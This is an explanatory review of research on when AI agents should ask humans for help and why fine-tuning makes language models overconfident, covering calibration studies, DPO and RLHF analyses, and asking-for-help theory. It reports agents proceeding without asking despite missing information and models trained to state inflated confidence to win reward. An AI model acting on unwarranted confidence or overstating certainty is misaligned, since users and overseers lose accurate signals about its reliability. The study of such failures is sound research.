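Research on finding such errors began with classifiers. Attenberg and colleagues studied two classifiers that flag web pages for advertisers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Checking pages at random is impractical when the important errors are rare. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech, so if a classifier is right 95% of the time on each kind of page, a checker must read about 20,000 pages on average to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless.

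They instead paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to submit pages that would fool the classifier. The reward rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents. For comparison, student interns checked pages sampled evenly across the range of confidence. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages the workers submitted and 9% of those the interns checked. For adult content, it was wrong on 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the errors the interns found were near misses. A new model trained on some of the errors could classify the rest fairly well, which shows that the errors had something in common. Because the workers were looking for failures, these percentages don't show how often confident errors occur in normal use.

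Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated part of the search for confident errors. In one test, the training images included only black dogs and only cats that were not black. A classifier can separate these by colour alone, and it will then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The search algorithm had no access to the training data. It sorted images that the classifier had labelled as cats with confidence above 65% into groups with similar features and confidence. It then drew one image at a time and asked an oracle, such as a human expert, for the true label. It could ask about only a fifth of the images. It drew more often from groups that had yielded more errors, but kept some draws for groups it had barely tried.

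The algorithm soon used few of its questions on white cats, where the classifier was usually right, and many on white chihuahuas and brown dogs. On the image data, it did better than random sampling, choosing the images with the lowest confidence, or choosing the images least similar to the training set, although the last method had the advantage of using the training data.

The 65% cut-off is a weakness. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, point out that even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong 35% of the time at that level. They ran tests on versions of the same four datasets. On two of these, confidence exceeded accuracy most when confidence was high. One was the cats and dogs dataset, and the other used a classifier trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews. In both, the test cases were unlike those in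 the training data. On the other two datasets, which contained sentences about films, the gap was largest at relatively low confidence, where a threshold rule would be more likely to catch the errors.

Searches like these find blind spots after the fact. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) used short hand-written checks to catch errors while a model was running. One of their systems detected vehicles in night-time street video, using a model trained on still photographs. A real car doesn't vanish for one frame and come back in the next, so one check raised an alarm when a detection flickered. Another looked for vehicles that appeared too briefly, and a third for three detections that overlapped heavily. Each check took at most 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues inspected 50 alarms from each check and found that 88% to 100%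 involved a real error by the model. Some of these errors were as high as the 94th percentile of the detector's confidence, so a monitor that looks for low confidence would not have flagged them. The inspection covered only cases that raised an alarm, so it doesn't show how many errors the checks missed.

A developer can write the same sort of check for an agent, but has to foresee the kind of mistake, though not the particular case. For instance, a check could stop the agent from deleting a set of files if somebody opened any of them this week. That would protect the invoice template however confident the agent is, but not the contracts, which nobody has opened for years.

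Researchers have since counted high-confidence errors in language models too. For an agent, it is harder to measure how much an answer would have helped without relying on the agent's own estimate, which may be zero for the reason above. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, did this by removing a piece of information from a task and then supplying it partway through, whether or not the agent would have asked for it. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that lacked the goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, close to the 80% they reached with full instructions. In separate sessions on simulated office tasks with missing information, Gemini 3 Flash could ask questions but asked none in 100 sessions. The model may not have considered that anything was missing, or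 it may have noticed the gap and gone ahead anyway.

### Asking because a case is unfamiliar

An agent can also ignore its confidence and ask for help when a case is unlike those it has dealt with before. In most earlier theoretical work on asking for help, the agent updated probabilities over a set of possible worlds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this works only if the set includes the true world or a good approximation of it. They measure the distance between cases instead.

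In the model, an agent faces T cases in turn. For each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable error, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T cases. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

Their first theorem shows that the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of cases it asks about shrinks towards zero as the number of cases, T, grows. This holds even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows all the cases in advance.

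The proof divides the danger among many small risks. For example, a million cases might be scattered evenly along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk of catastrophe that averages 1 in 40,000 and never exceeds 1 in 20,000. Which action is safe varies from section to section, with no pattern. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. Each mistake is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the agent's chance of avoiding one across all of them is only about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid one.

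The second theorem shows when the agent can safely ask less and less often. It requires that what the mentor does in one case be nearly as safe in a similar case. If x and x′ are two cases, π(x) is the mentor's action in case x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, then for some constant K

$$\bigl|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\bigr|\;\le\;K\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The mentor's policy must also be fixed and belong to a class of policies that the agent knows and could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the cases don't cluster too tightly (both are standard measures of how hard a class is to learn). In the first theorem's example, the policy has a separate arbitrary rule for every section, and the number of sections grows with T, so no such class contains it.

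Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and share of cases in which the agent asks both go to zero as T grows. The agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers and normally follows it. Before acting, it finds the nearest earlier case in which the mentor answered with the action it is about to take. If that case is too far from the current one, it asks the mentor. It also asks in a small random share of all cases to keep learning. The agent makes few mistakes because it keeps learning, and each does little harm because the distance test ensures that the mentor chose the same action in a similar case.

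Gulati and colleagues summarise this work as a proof that agents must ask at a linear rate or risk catastrophe. That is true of the first theorem but leaves out the second, which allows the share of questions to fall, though only very slowly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn high reward. It bounds the number of questions by a multiple of $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where T is the number of cases and n is the number of features that describe a case. With the multiplier set to 1 for illustration, the bound for a million cases is as follows.

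| Features describing a case (n) | Questions in a million cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

These are upper limits, and a better algorithm might need far fewer. Plaut and Liévano-Karim's team expect that starting the agent with a set of past examples would help considerably, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

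An agent can register that a case is different without representing the meaning it missed. This answers an objection to all such rules, that no rule can flag what it doesn't represent. Suppose the agent never thought of "replaced by a newer version", and the mentor has approved many deletions, all of them temporary files and duplicate photos. Signed contracts are a long distance from any of those, so the agent asks, and it learns about the third meaning from the reply.

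But the same objection applies to the choice of distance measure. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps just above 3 mm, a distance based on size alone will treat two very different cases as similar. The agent doesn't need an explicit list of the features that matter, but its distance measure has to reflect them, and the 2025 paper concedes that this amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases, which nobody has. Relying on distance also did poorly in the cats and dogs example, where picking the images least similar to the training data was a worse way to find the classifier's errors than the guided search.

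An imperfect detector can lose most of the benefit of asking. In the 1,000-request example, acting on everything wastes 497 minutes, and asking about exactly the 50 novel requests reduces that to 297. A detector that flags 60% of the novel requests and 10% of the routine ones reduces it only to 447. If the same detector flags 20% of the routine requests instead, the total rises to 518 minutes, more than if the agent never asked.

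Even a perfect distance measure fails if the difference isn't in the input. Suppose a new colleague takes over the folder and also says "delete the old files", but uses "old" to mean replaced versions. The request looks exactly like dozens that the agent has handled correctly. The second theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed and depends only on what the agent can see. Of the algorithm's two reasons for asking, only the random one still applies. An agent that asks at random about 3% of requests would, on average, carry out about 32 of the new colleague's requests before it first asked what "old" meant.

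## Calibration measured before and after fine-tuning

To measure how fine-tuning affects a model's confidence, researchers ask a base model, which has only been pre-trained, and its fine-tuned version the same questions. They record the confidence of each answer, grade the answers, and compare the two models' calibration. Researchers can do this only when the developer has released both versions and a program can grade the answers, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models answering trivia or multiple-choice questions.

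Comparisons of calibration before and after fine-tuning are rarely exact, because the prompts and answers differ in format. A base model only continues text, so researchers usually show it a few worked examples, and it follows the pattern with a short answer, such as a name. A fine-tuned model takes a user's message in a chat format and may reply with a whole sentence. These differences alone can change a confidence measure based on token probabilities.

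In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided that the prompt listed the options with letters. The RLHF models they trained from these looked badly miscalibrated, although a single temperature correction largely fixed this on three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed a similar loss of calibration after RLHF. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues also found that the chat version of Llama-2-70B generally had worse-calibrated token probabilities than the base version. But the chat version had gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

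### Five pairs of models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions. Each model gave its most likely answer, and its confidence was the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Huang and colleagues counted the wrong answers with a confidence of 95% or more. The shares in the table are calculated from these counts.

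| Model | Errors at 95% or more, base → tuned | Share of answers at that level that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

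After fine-tuning, the number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of the rise comes from the tuned models giving more answers at this confidence level, whether right or wrong. Mistral-7B gave 2,475 such answers before fine-tuning and 5,499 after. The share of these answers that are wrong is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than the number of wrong answers. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of them. All five base models meet that standard, and none of the tuned models do.

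An agent that asks only when its confidence is below 95% would act on all of these errors. That threshold is right if a question takes one minute and a mistake wastes twenty. An agent using the base Mistral model's confidence would waste 1,940 minutes by acting on all 2,475 answers, less than the 2,475 minutes it would take to ask about them. An agent using the tuned model's confidence would waste 27,320 minutes by acting on all 5,499, about five times as long as asking would take.

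A higher threshold helps only a little. When Huang and colleagues set aside the least confident 30% of the answers given with over 95% confidence, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 79.1% for the tuned Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 82.0% for Qwen3-8B, still far below 95%. In one case, Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99.2% confidence. Two annotators checked 500 of the high-confidence errors without knowing which model had made them and confirmed 493 as real factual mistakes, so very few of them were marking errors.

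### Looking for the doubt somewhere else

Checking whether repeated samples agree, another possible confidence signal, may miss many of these errors. Huang and colleagues asked for ten more answers to each question, with moderate randomness, and found that 68.4% of the errors recurred. Some repetition follows from how they chose the errors. If a three-token answer has an average token probability of 95%, the whole answer has a probability of about 86%, so the model will repeat it in most samples and the extra samples will add little information.

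The same was true of semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers vary in meaning. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in the base models but 0.51 in the tuned ones, hardly better than chance. So fine-tuning had harmed discrimination as well as calibration, and recalibration can't restore discrimination.

Some of the lost information remained in the model's internal activations. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these activations to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. After ten passes of DPO, classifiers on the middle and later layers reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80, about the same as for the base model. Developers could use such a classifier to decide when an agent should ask a human, but they would need access to the model's weights, which they don't have when they use a commercial model through an interface.

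Changing the prompt gave mixed results. Huang and colleagues told four tuned models to answer "I do not know" unless they were completely confident, using 4,422 questions, half of which the models had previously got confidently wrong and half confidently right. With Qwen3-8B, which accounted for about 600 of each kind, the prompt removed 449 errors but also lost 209 right answers. They count this as a failure because they require a method to keep 97% of right answers, and within that limit nothing they tried removed more than 8.3% of the errors. That limit suits a model that can only answer or abstain. An agent that could ask a human would lose only about the time it takes to ask a question on each of the 209, which is worthwhile if a mistake wastes twenty times as much. However, the prompt is not a general solution, because it removed only 8% of the errors in Mistral-7B and 5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

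An agent may also ask a human, get the right answer and still make the mistake that asking was meant to prevent. When Huang and colleagues put the correct fact into the prompt for 1,404 of Mistral's confident errors, the model still got roughly three in ten wrong.

### Chat format or training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) raises the possibility that the chat format, rather than the training, causes the miscalibration. Tuned models tend to open with words such as "Certainly", and earlier researchers had tested them only in the chat format. Huang and colleagues tested this possibility by giving the tuned models the question without chat formatting. The table shows the number of errors made at 95% confidence or more.

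| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many such errors as the base models, so the format can't be the whole explanation. But Huang and colleagues' counts don't support their claim that the changed weights cause most of the overconfidence. About half of the increase remains without the format for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and a seventh for Llama-3-8B. The test is also imperfect because the prompts in their appendix give the base model two worked examples and the tuned model none.

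The larger number is the relevant one for deployment, because agents normally run in the chat format. Knowing the split helps in fixing the problem, since changing a prompt is much easier than retraining a model.

### Which stage of training does the damage

The developers of Tülu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, released a checkpoint after every stage of training. Huang and colleagues gave each checkpoint the same 22,267 questions.

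| Checkpoint | Answers at 95% confidence or more | Errors among them | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7% | 63 | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 14% | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 24% | 621 | 12% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 28% | 852 | 13% |

DPO added 363 errors, more than instruction tuning (195) or reinforcement learning (231). But instruction tuning doubled the share of very confident answers that were wrong, which no later stage did. Answers were about three tokens long at every checkpoint, so changes in length don't distort the comparison.

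In a second sequence, which starts from Mistral-7B, the errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after instruction tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The drop is misleading, because the instruction-tuned model answered in sentences of about a dozen tokens. A sentence can be phrased in many ways, so the average probability of its tokens rarely reaches 95%, even when the model gives the fact itself a high probability. With the cut-off at 80%, the instruction-tuned model made 1,473 errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

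*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring confidence in an answer's meaning instead of its wording. Among three closely related Mistral-7B checkpoints, it finds that the DPO model is significantly miscalibrated and that the base and instruction-tuned models are better calibrated. This supports the view that preference fine-tuning harms calibration more than instruction tuning does, at least in the Mistral family.

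Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They started from LLaMA-7B and measured calibration on predicting the next word of ordinary text, naming people and places in Wikipedia passages, and answering multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and more so with longer training. Calibration worsened most with Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by a language model, and less with more varied responses written by thousands of volunteers. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model did not make calibration significantly worse, even after three passes through the data.

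The RLHF result is weaker than it looks, partly because Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for that stage, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA prevented most of the damage to calibration, with calibration error often changing by only about 0.001 during training. Their RLHF run also started from a model that was already miscalibrated, and GPT-4 ranked the responses instead of people. The experiment shows that a light form of RLHF can leave calibration about where it was, but not what full RLHF does to a well-calibrated model.

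Findings on instruction tuning conflict less than the headlines suggest. It worsened calibration in Zhu's experiments and doubled the share of wrong answers in the Tülu sequence. The harm seems to depend on the data and on how much training changes the weights, so the name of a training stage doesn't reliably predict its effect on a particular model.

### Putting a ceiling on preference training

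Huang and colleagues also changed DPO itself. DPO widens the gap in probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one, relative to the model before training. The standard loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however wide it already is. Their version, bounded dynamic margin DPO, puts a ceiling on the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ln\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\;M)\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad M=M_0\exp\Bigl(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln|V|}\Bigr).$$

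Here Δ is the gap in log-probability, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. H is the entropy of the starting model's first token, which measures how unsure the model is about how to begin, and |V| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once βΔ reaches the ceiling M, the pair no longer affects the weights. With the paper's main settings, M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the ceiling falls from 3.8 when the starting model is certain to 1.4 when it is as unsure as possible.

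Huang and colleagues compared standard DPO with a bounded version on a Mistral-7B model that had already been fine-tuned and made 1,615 high-confidence errors. After eight passes through 3,000 preference pairs, the model made 2,409 such errors with standard DPO and 1,559 with the bounded version. The difference of 850 is the 35.3% reduction they report, but 794 of those are errors that standard DPO had added. The bounded version made only 56 fewer than the starting model.

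Training for eight passes is also a deliberate stress test. After one pass, the two methods differed by 39 errors, or 2.4%. The bounded version reduced the most confident errors, but its overall calibration worsened with more training. Its ECE rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.363 after ten, compared with 0.410 for standard DPO.

Having a ceiling seems to matter more than adjusting it for uncertainty. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, standard DPO produced 153 high-confidence errors, a fixed ceiling produced 142, and each of nine adjustable ceilings produced between 138 and 143. The method is a promising way to stop long preference training from making overconfidence worse, but developers would still need another way to correct a model that was overconfident to begin with.

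### How firm the numbers are

The evidence that high-confidence errors rise after fine-tuning is much stronger than the evidence for how much they rise. For Qwen3-8B, they rise from 50 to 1,768 (a factor of 35) in the comparison of five pairs, but from 92 to 924 (a factor of 10) in the test of chat formatting, which used the same number of questions. The counts for Mistral-7B also differ. The increase is steep in every version of the counts, but the factor of 35 is not reliable enough to use in calculations.

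Accuracy is a bigger puzzle because the reported results conflict. In the main comparison, it fell by 8 to 11 percentage points after fine-tuning, which would create overconfidence even if the model's confidence stayed the same. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, that fall alone would have raised the ECE from 0.017 to around 0.1. The ECE reached 0.264, so the model's confidence must have risen as well. But in Huang and colleagues' breakdown by question set, accuracy goes up. Mistral-7B improves from 28.5% to 38.2% on one set and from 45.1% to 59.6% on the other, which is inconsistent with an overall fall from 52.3% to 41.6%. Calibration gets much worse in both versions of the results, so the finding of overconfidence doesn't depend on which is right.

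Fine-tuning does not worsen calibration in every model. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, including two sizes of LLaVA, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration worsened on some sets of questions but improved on more of them. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) finds that post-training often, but not always, makes language models overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

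Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for accepting a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and added a smaller reward for words such as "certainly" and "definitely". Calibration did not collapse. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

The experiment was too small to detect a change of that size, as Sahoo acknowledges. The model may also have rarely earned the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer, since it corrected the user in two of three conversations sampled before training. Sahoo calls the starting model a base model, but Huang and colleagues list that checkpoint as the fine-tuned version, so the result is weak evidence about the step from a base model to a chat model. Still, it suggests that briefly rewarding an already tuned model for agreeing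 with wrong answers need not make it much more overconfident on questions where no user is pressing for agreement.

### Confidence that the model states

After RLHF, a model may still state a reasonable percentage for its confidence even if its token probabilities are poorly calibrated. Tian and colleagues asked five chat models for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Most of the developers didn't provide token probabilities, so the main results instead compare the stated percentages with estimates based on agreement among ten samples. The table shows the calibration error of each, with the agreement-based estimates first, and lower is better.

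| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ (school science) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.445 → 0.350 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 → 0.068 | 0.256 → 0.234 | 0.451 → 0.389 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.072 | 0.181 → 0.204 | 0.409 → 0.345 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.432 → 0.440 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.405 → 0.386 |

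The stated percentage was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The gain was often larger when the model first gave four possible answers with a probability for each. This cut GPT-4's error on science questions from 0.201 to 0.056. An agent could similarly list several meanings of "old" before rating its confidence in one of them, though Tian and colleagues tested only factual questions.

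Better-calibrated confidence scores weren't always better at discrimination, which means separating the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. A rule for when to ask a human depends on discrimination. On TriviaQA and SciQ, Llama-2's stated percentages were better calibrated than its agreement scores but worse at discrimination.

These results concern stated confidence, so they are compatible with the finding that fine-tuning harms the calibration of token probabilities. Tian and colleagues did not ask the base models to state their confidence, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning harms stated confidence too. Even the best figures are for trivia. Matsnev tested GPT-5.1, a much later model, on agent tasks and found far larger errors in its stated confidence.

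### From factual questions to agents

The evidence on short factual answers is good enough to act on. A developer who uses a fine-tuned open-weight model's token probabilities to decide when an agent asks a human should expect the agent to ask too rarely. Even though the base model is well calibrated, the developer should measure the fine-tuned model's success rate near the asking threshold before relying on that threshold.

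An agent's decisions differ from these tests in ways that could increase or reduce its overconfidence. Most of the models answered immediately, whereas an agent may reason at length, search a folder or read documentation before it acts. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts good calibration only for base models that answer without reasoning first, so an agent's calibration might differ from the test results even before fine-tuning. The open-weight models that Huang and colleagues tested are also far smaller than the strongest current ones, and the tests on larger models date from 2022 and 2023.

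The questions also had a single right answer, whereas a request like "delete the old files" has none until the user explains it. Overconfidence about trivia may not carry over to such requests. No model in these experiments could consult a user, so the experiments couldn't show whether models fail to ask when they should.

The before-and-after design would be difficult to extend to agents because a base model that only continues text can't reliably carry out a task with tools. That leaves little to compare the fine-tuned agent with. Researchers can instead compare checkpoints from later stages of training, or measure an agent's confidence against its success on whole tasks.

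## Why training raises confidence

A model's confidence usually rises above its accuracy after fine-tuning, at least on factual questions, but comparing models before and after doesn't show why. The cause matters to agent builders because it determines which confidence signal is inflated and what would correct it.

### What keeps a base model calibrated

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast, is strictly proper. If an action has a 70% chance of success, a report of 70% gives an expected squared error of 0.21, and a report of 95% gives 0.27. Any report other than 70% gives an expected error above 0.21.

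Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. With absolute error instead of squared error, a model that is 70% confident has an expected error of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it scores better by claiming certainty. ECE isn't proper either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push ECE towards zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, as signal A did in the clean-up jobs.

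Pre-training uses a proper score. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. If a model gave too much probability to the texts it rates above some cut-off, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. Their argument covers calibration at one cut-off at a time, which they acknowledge is a weaker property than a low ECE.

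Preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers replace this loss with others. That removes the pressure towards calibration but does not by itself raise confidence.

### Reward models that prefer high scores

In RLHF, a reward model learns from human comparisons to score responses, and the language model then trains to produce high-scoring ones, often with an algorithm called PPO. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour stated confidence regardless of a response's quality. They took pairs of responses in which one was known to be better and added a line stating a confidence, a random whole number from either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3. When two copies of a response differed only in that line, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the response was the worse one of its pair.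 When the worse response stated high confidence and the better one stated low confidence, the reward models scored the worse response higher much more often.

They then trained Llama3-8B in several ways and asked it to state its confidence. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, when the model answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
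|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Plus ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| Plus PPO with some prompts that request a confidence score | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| Plus PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| Plus PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

Here ordinary PPO lowered the ECE, as it did in 9 of the 12 comparisons Leng and colleagues ran with this model, although they write that it harms calibration. PPO probably still raised confidence. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, and by that estimate confidence rose in all 12 comparisons. The ECE fell in most of them because accuracy rose by more.

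The third row is better evidence for the mechanism. The prompts in ordinary PPO training didn't request a confidence score, so the reward model had little opportunity to reward a high one. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts did request one, the model learned to give nearly the same high score every time. Its estimated confidence on CommonsenseQA reached 99.7%, and AUROC fell almost to chance.

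PPO-M and PPO-C are the two remedies. PPO-M first retrains the reward model to prefer a high score on the better response of a pair and a low score on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence line, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose $\bar r$ is 2. A response that earns 3 ends up with 3.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 2.4 if it states 20%. A response that earns 1 ends up with 0.2 at 90% and 1.6 at 20%.

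Both remedies are easy to use because they don't require a set of known right answers. But the PPO-C adjustment is linear in s, so the best strategy is to report 100% confidence for any response likely to beat the average and 0% for the rest. The adjustment is therefore not a proper scoring rule, though in practice it lowered ECE considerably. On CommonsenseQA, neither remedy improved AUROC over the instruction-tuned model. A developer whose agent asks for help when its confidence falls below a threshold would therefore gain little there that raising the threshold couldn't provide.

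The main weakness of this explanation is that its evidence comes from responses with an added confidence score. Leng and colleagues note that preference data generally lack such scores, so their test doesn't show how strongly reward models favour a confident tone in ordinary prose. The explanation also covers only stated confidence, so high token probabilities need a different one.

### A preference loss without a ceiling

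DPO has no separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs in which people preferred response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. Let π be the model in training and π_ref the model before training. The gap between the two responses is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

and the loss on the pair, with its slope, is

$$\ell(\Delta)=-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)=\ln\bigl(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\bigr),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta}=-\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}.$$

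The slope is negative for every Δ, so if the preferred response is always the same in the data, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and reaches zero only in the limit of an infinite gap. The slope also shrinks slowly. With β = 0.1, it is still more than half its initial size at a gap of 10, when training has already multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by about 22,000.

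Disagreement among raters can limit the gap Δ. If 70% of people prefer the first response and the data include both verdicts in that proportion, the loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 0.7. At β = 0.1, that gap still multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 4,800. If the data record only one verdict for the pair, the gap has no limit.

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call the result preference collapse, meaning that the model favours the preferred response by more than people do. They argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. The loss alone doesn't prove this, because training can widen the gap between the two responses by making the rejected one less likely without making the preferred one more likely,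 and because the pairs compare whole responses rather than facts. The experiment by Huang and colleagues is more direct evidence that the missing ceiling matters, because a ceiling on the gap prevented most of the high-confidence errors that long DPO training added.

Xiao and colleagues tried to restore calibration in four preference-tuned models by training them further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. On similar questions, expected calibration error fell from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065, compared with 0.060–0.113 for temperature scaling. On questions from a different source, temperature scaling did as well as the further training or slightly better for two models, and clearly worse for the other two.

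This shows that developers can repair the damage, but not that preference collapse caused it. Xiao and colleagues also chose models with notably poor calibration, passing over the official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent. When they trained a model to minimise calibration error alone, it reached an ECE near zero but an accuracy of only 25%, the same as random guessing among four options. ECE allows this because it is an improper score.

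### Full marks for a lucky guess

Suppose a model is 30% sure of a date. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing still has the higher average score when the model is only 1% sure. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes.

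They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right then gains from answering only when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>t.$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and the confidence threshold is t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer given at 30% confidence is then worth −1.8 points on average, and one given at 80% is worth 0.2. The same formula applies to asking a human. If an agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%, a wrong answer should lose 9 points.

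Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's changes to a program pass a set of tests. They point out that this kind of grading also gives no credit for asking for clarification.

This explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model that guesses when it has a 30% chance of being right, and would say so if asked, is well calibrated. If right-or-wrong training teaches an agent to act on that 30% chance, better calibration won't make it ask a human, but changing the reward might. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger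 models.

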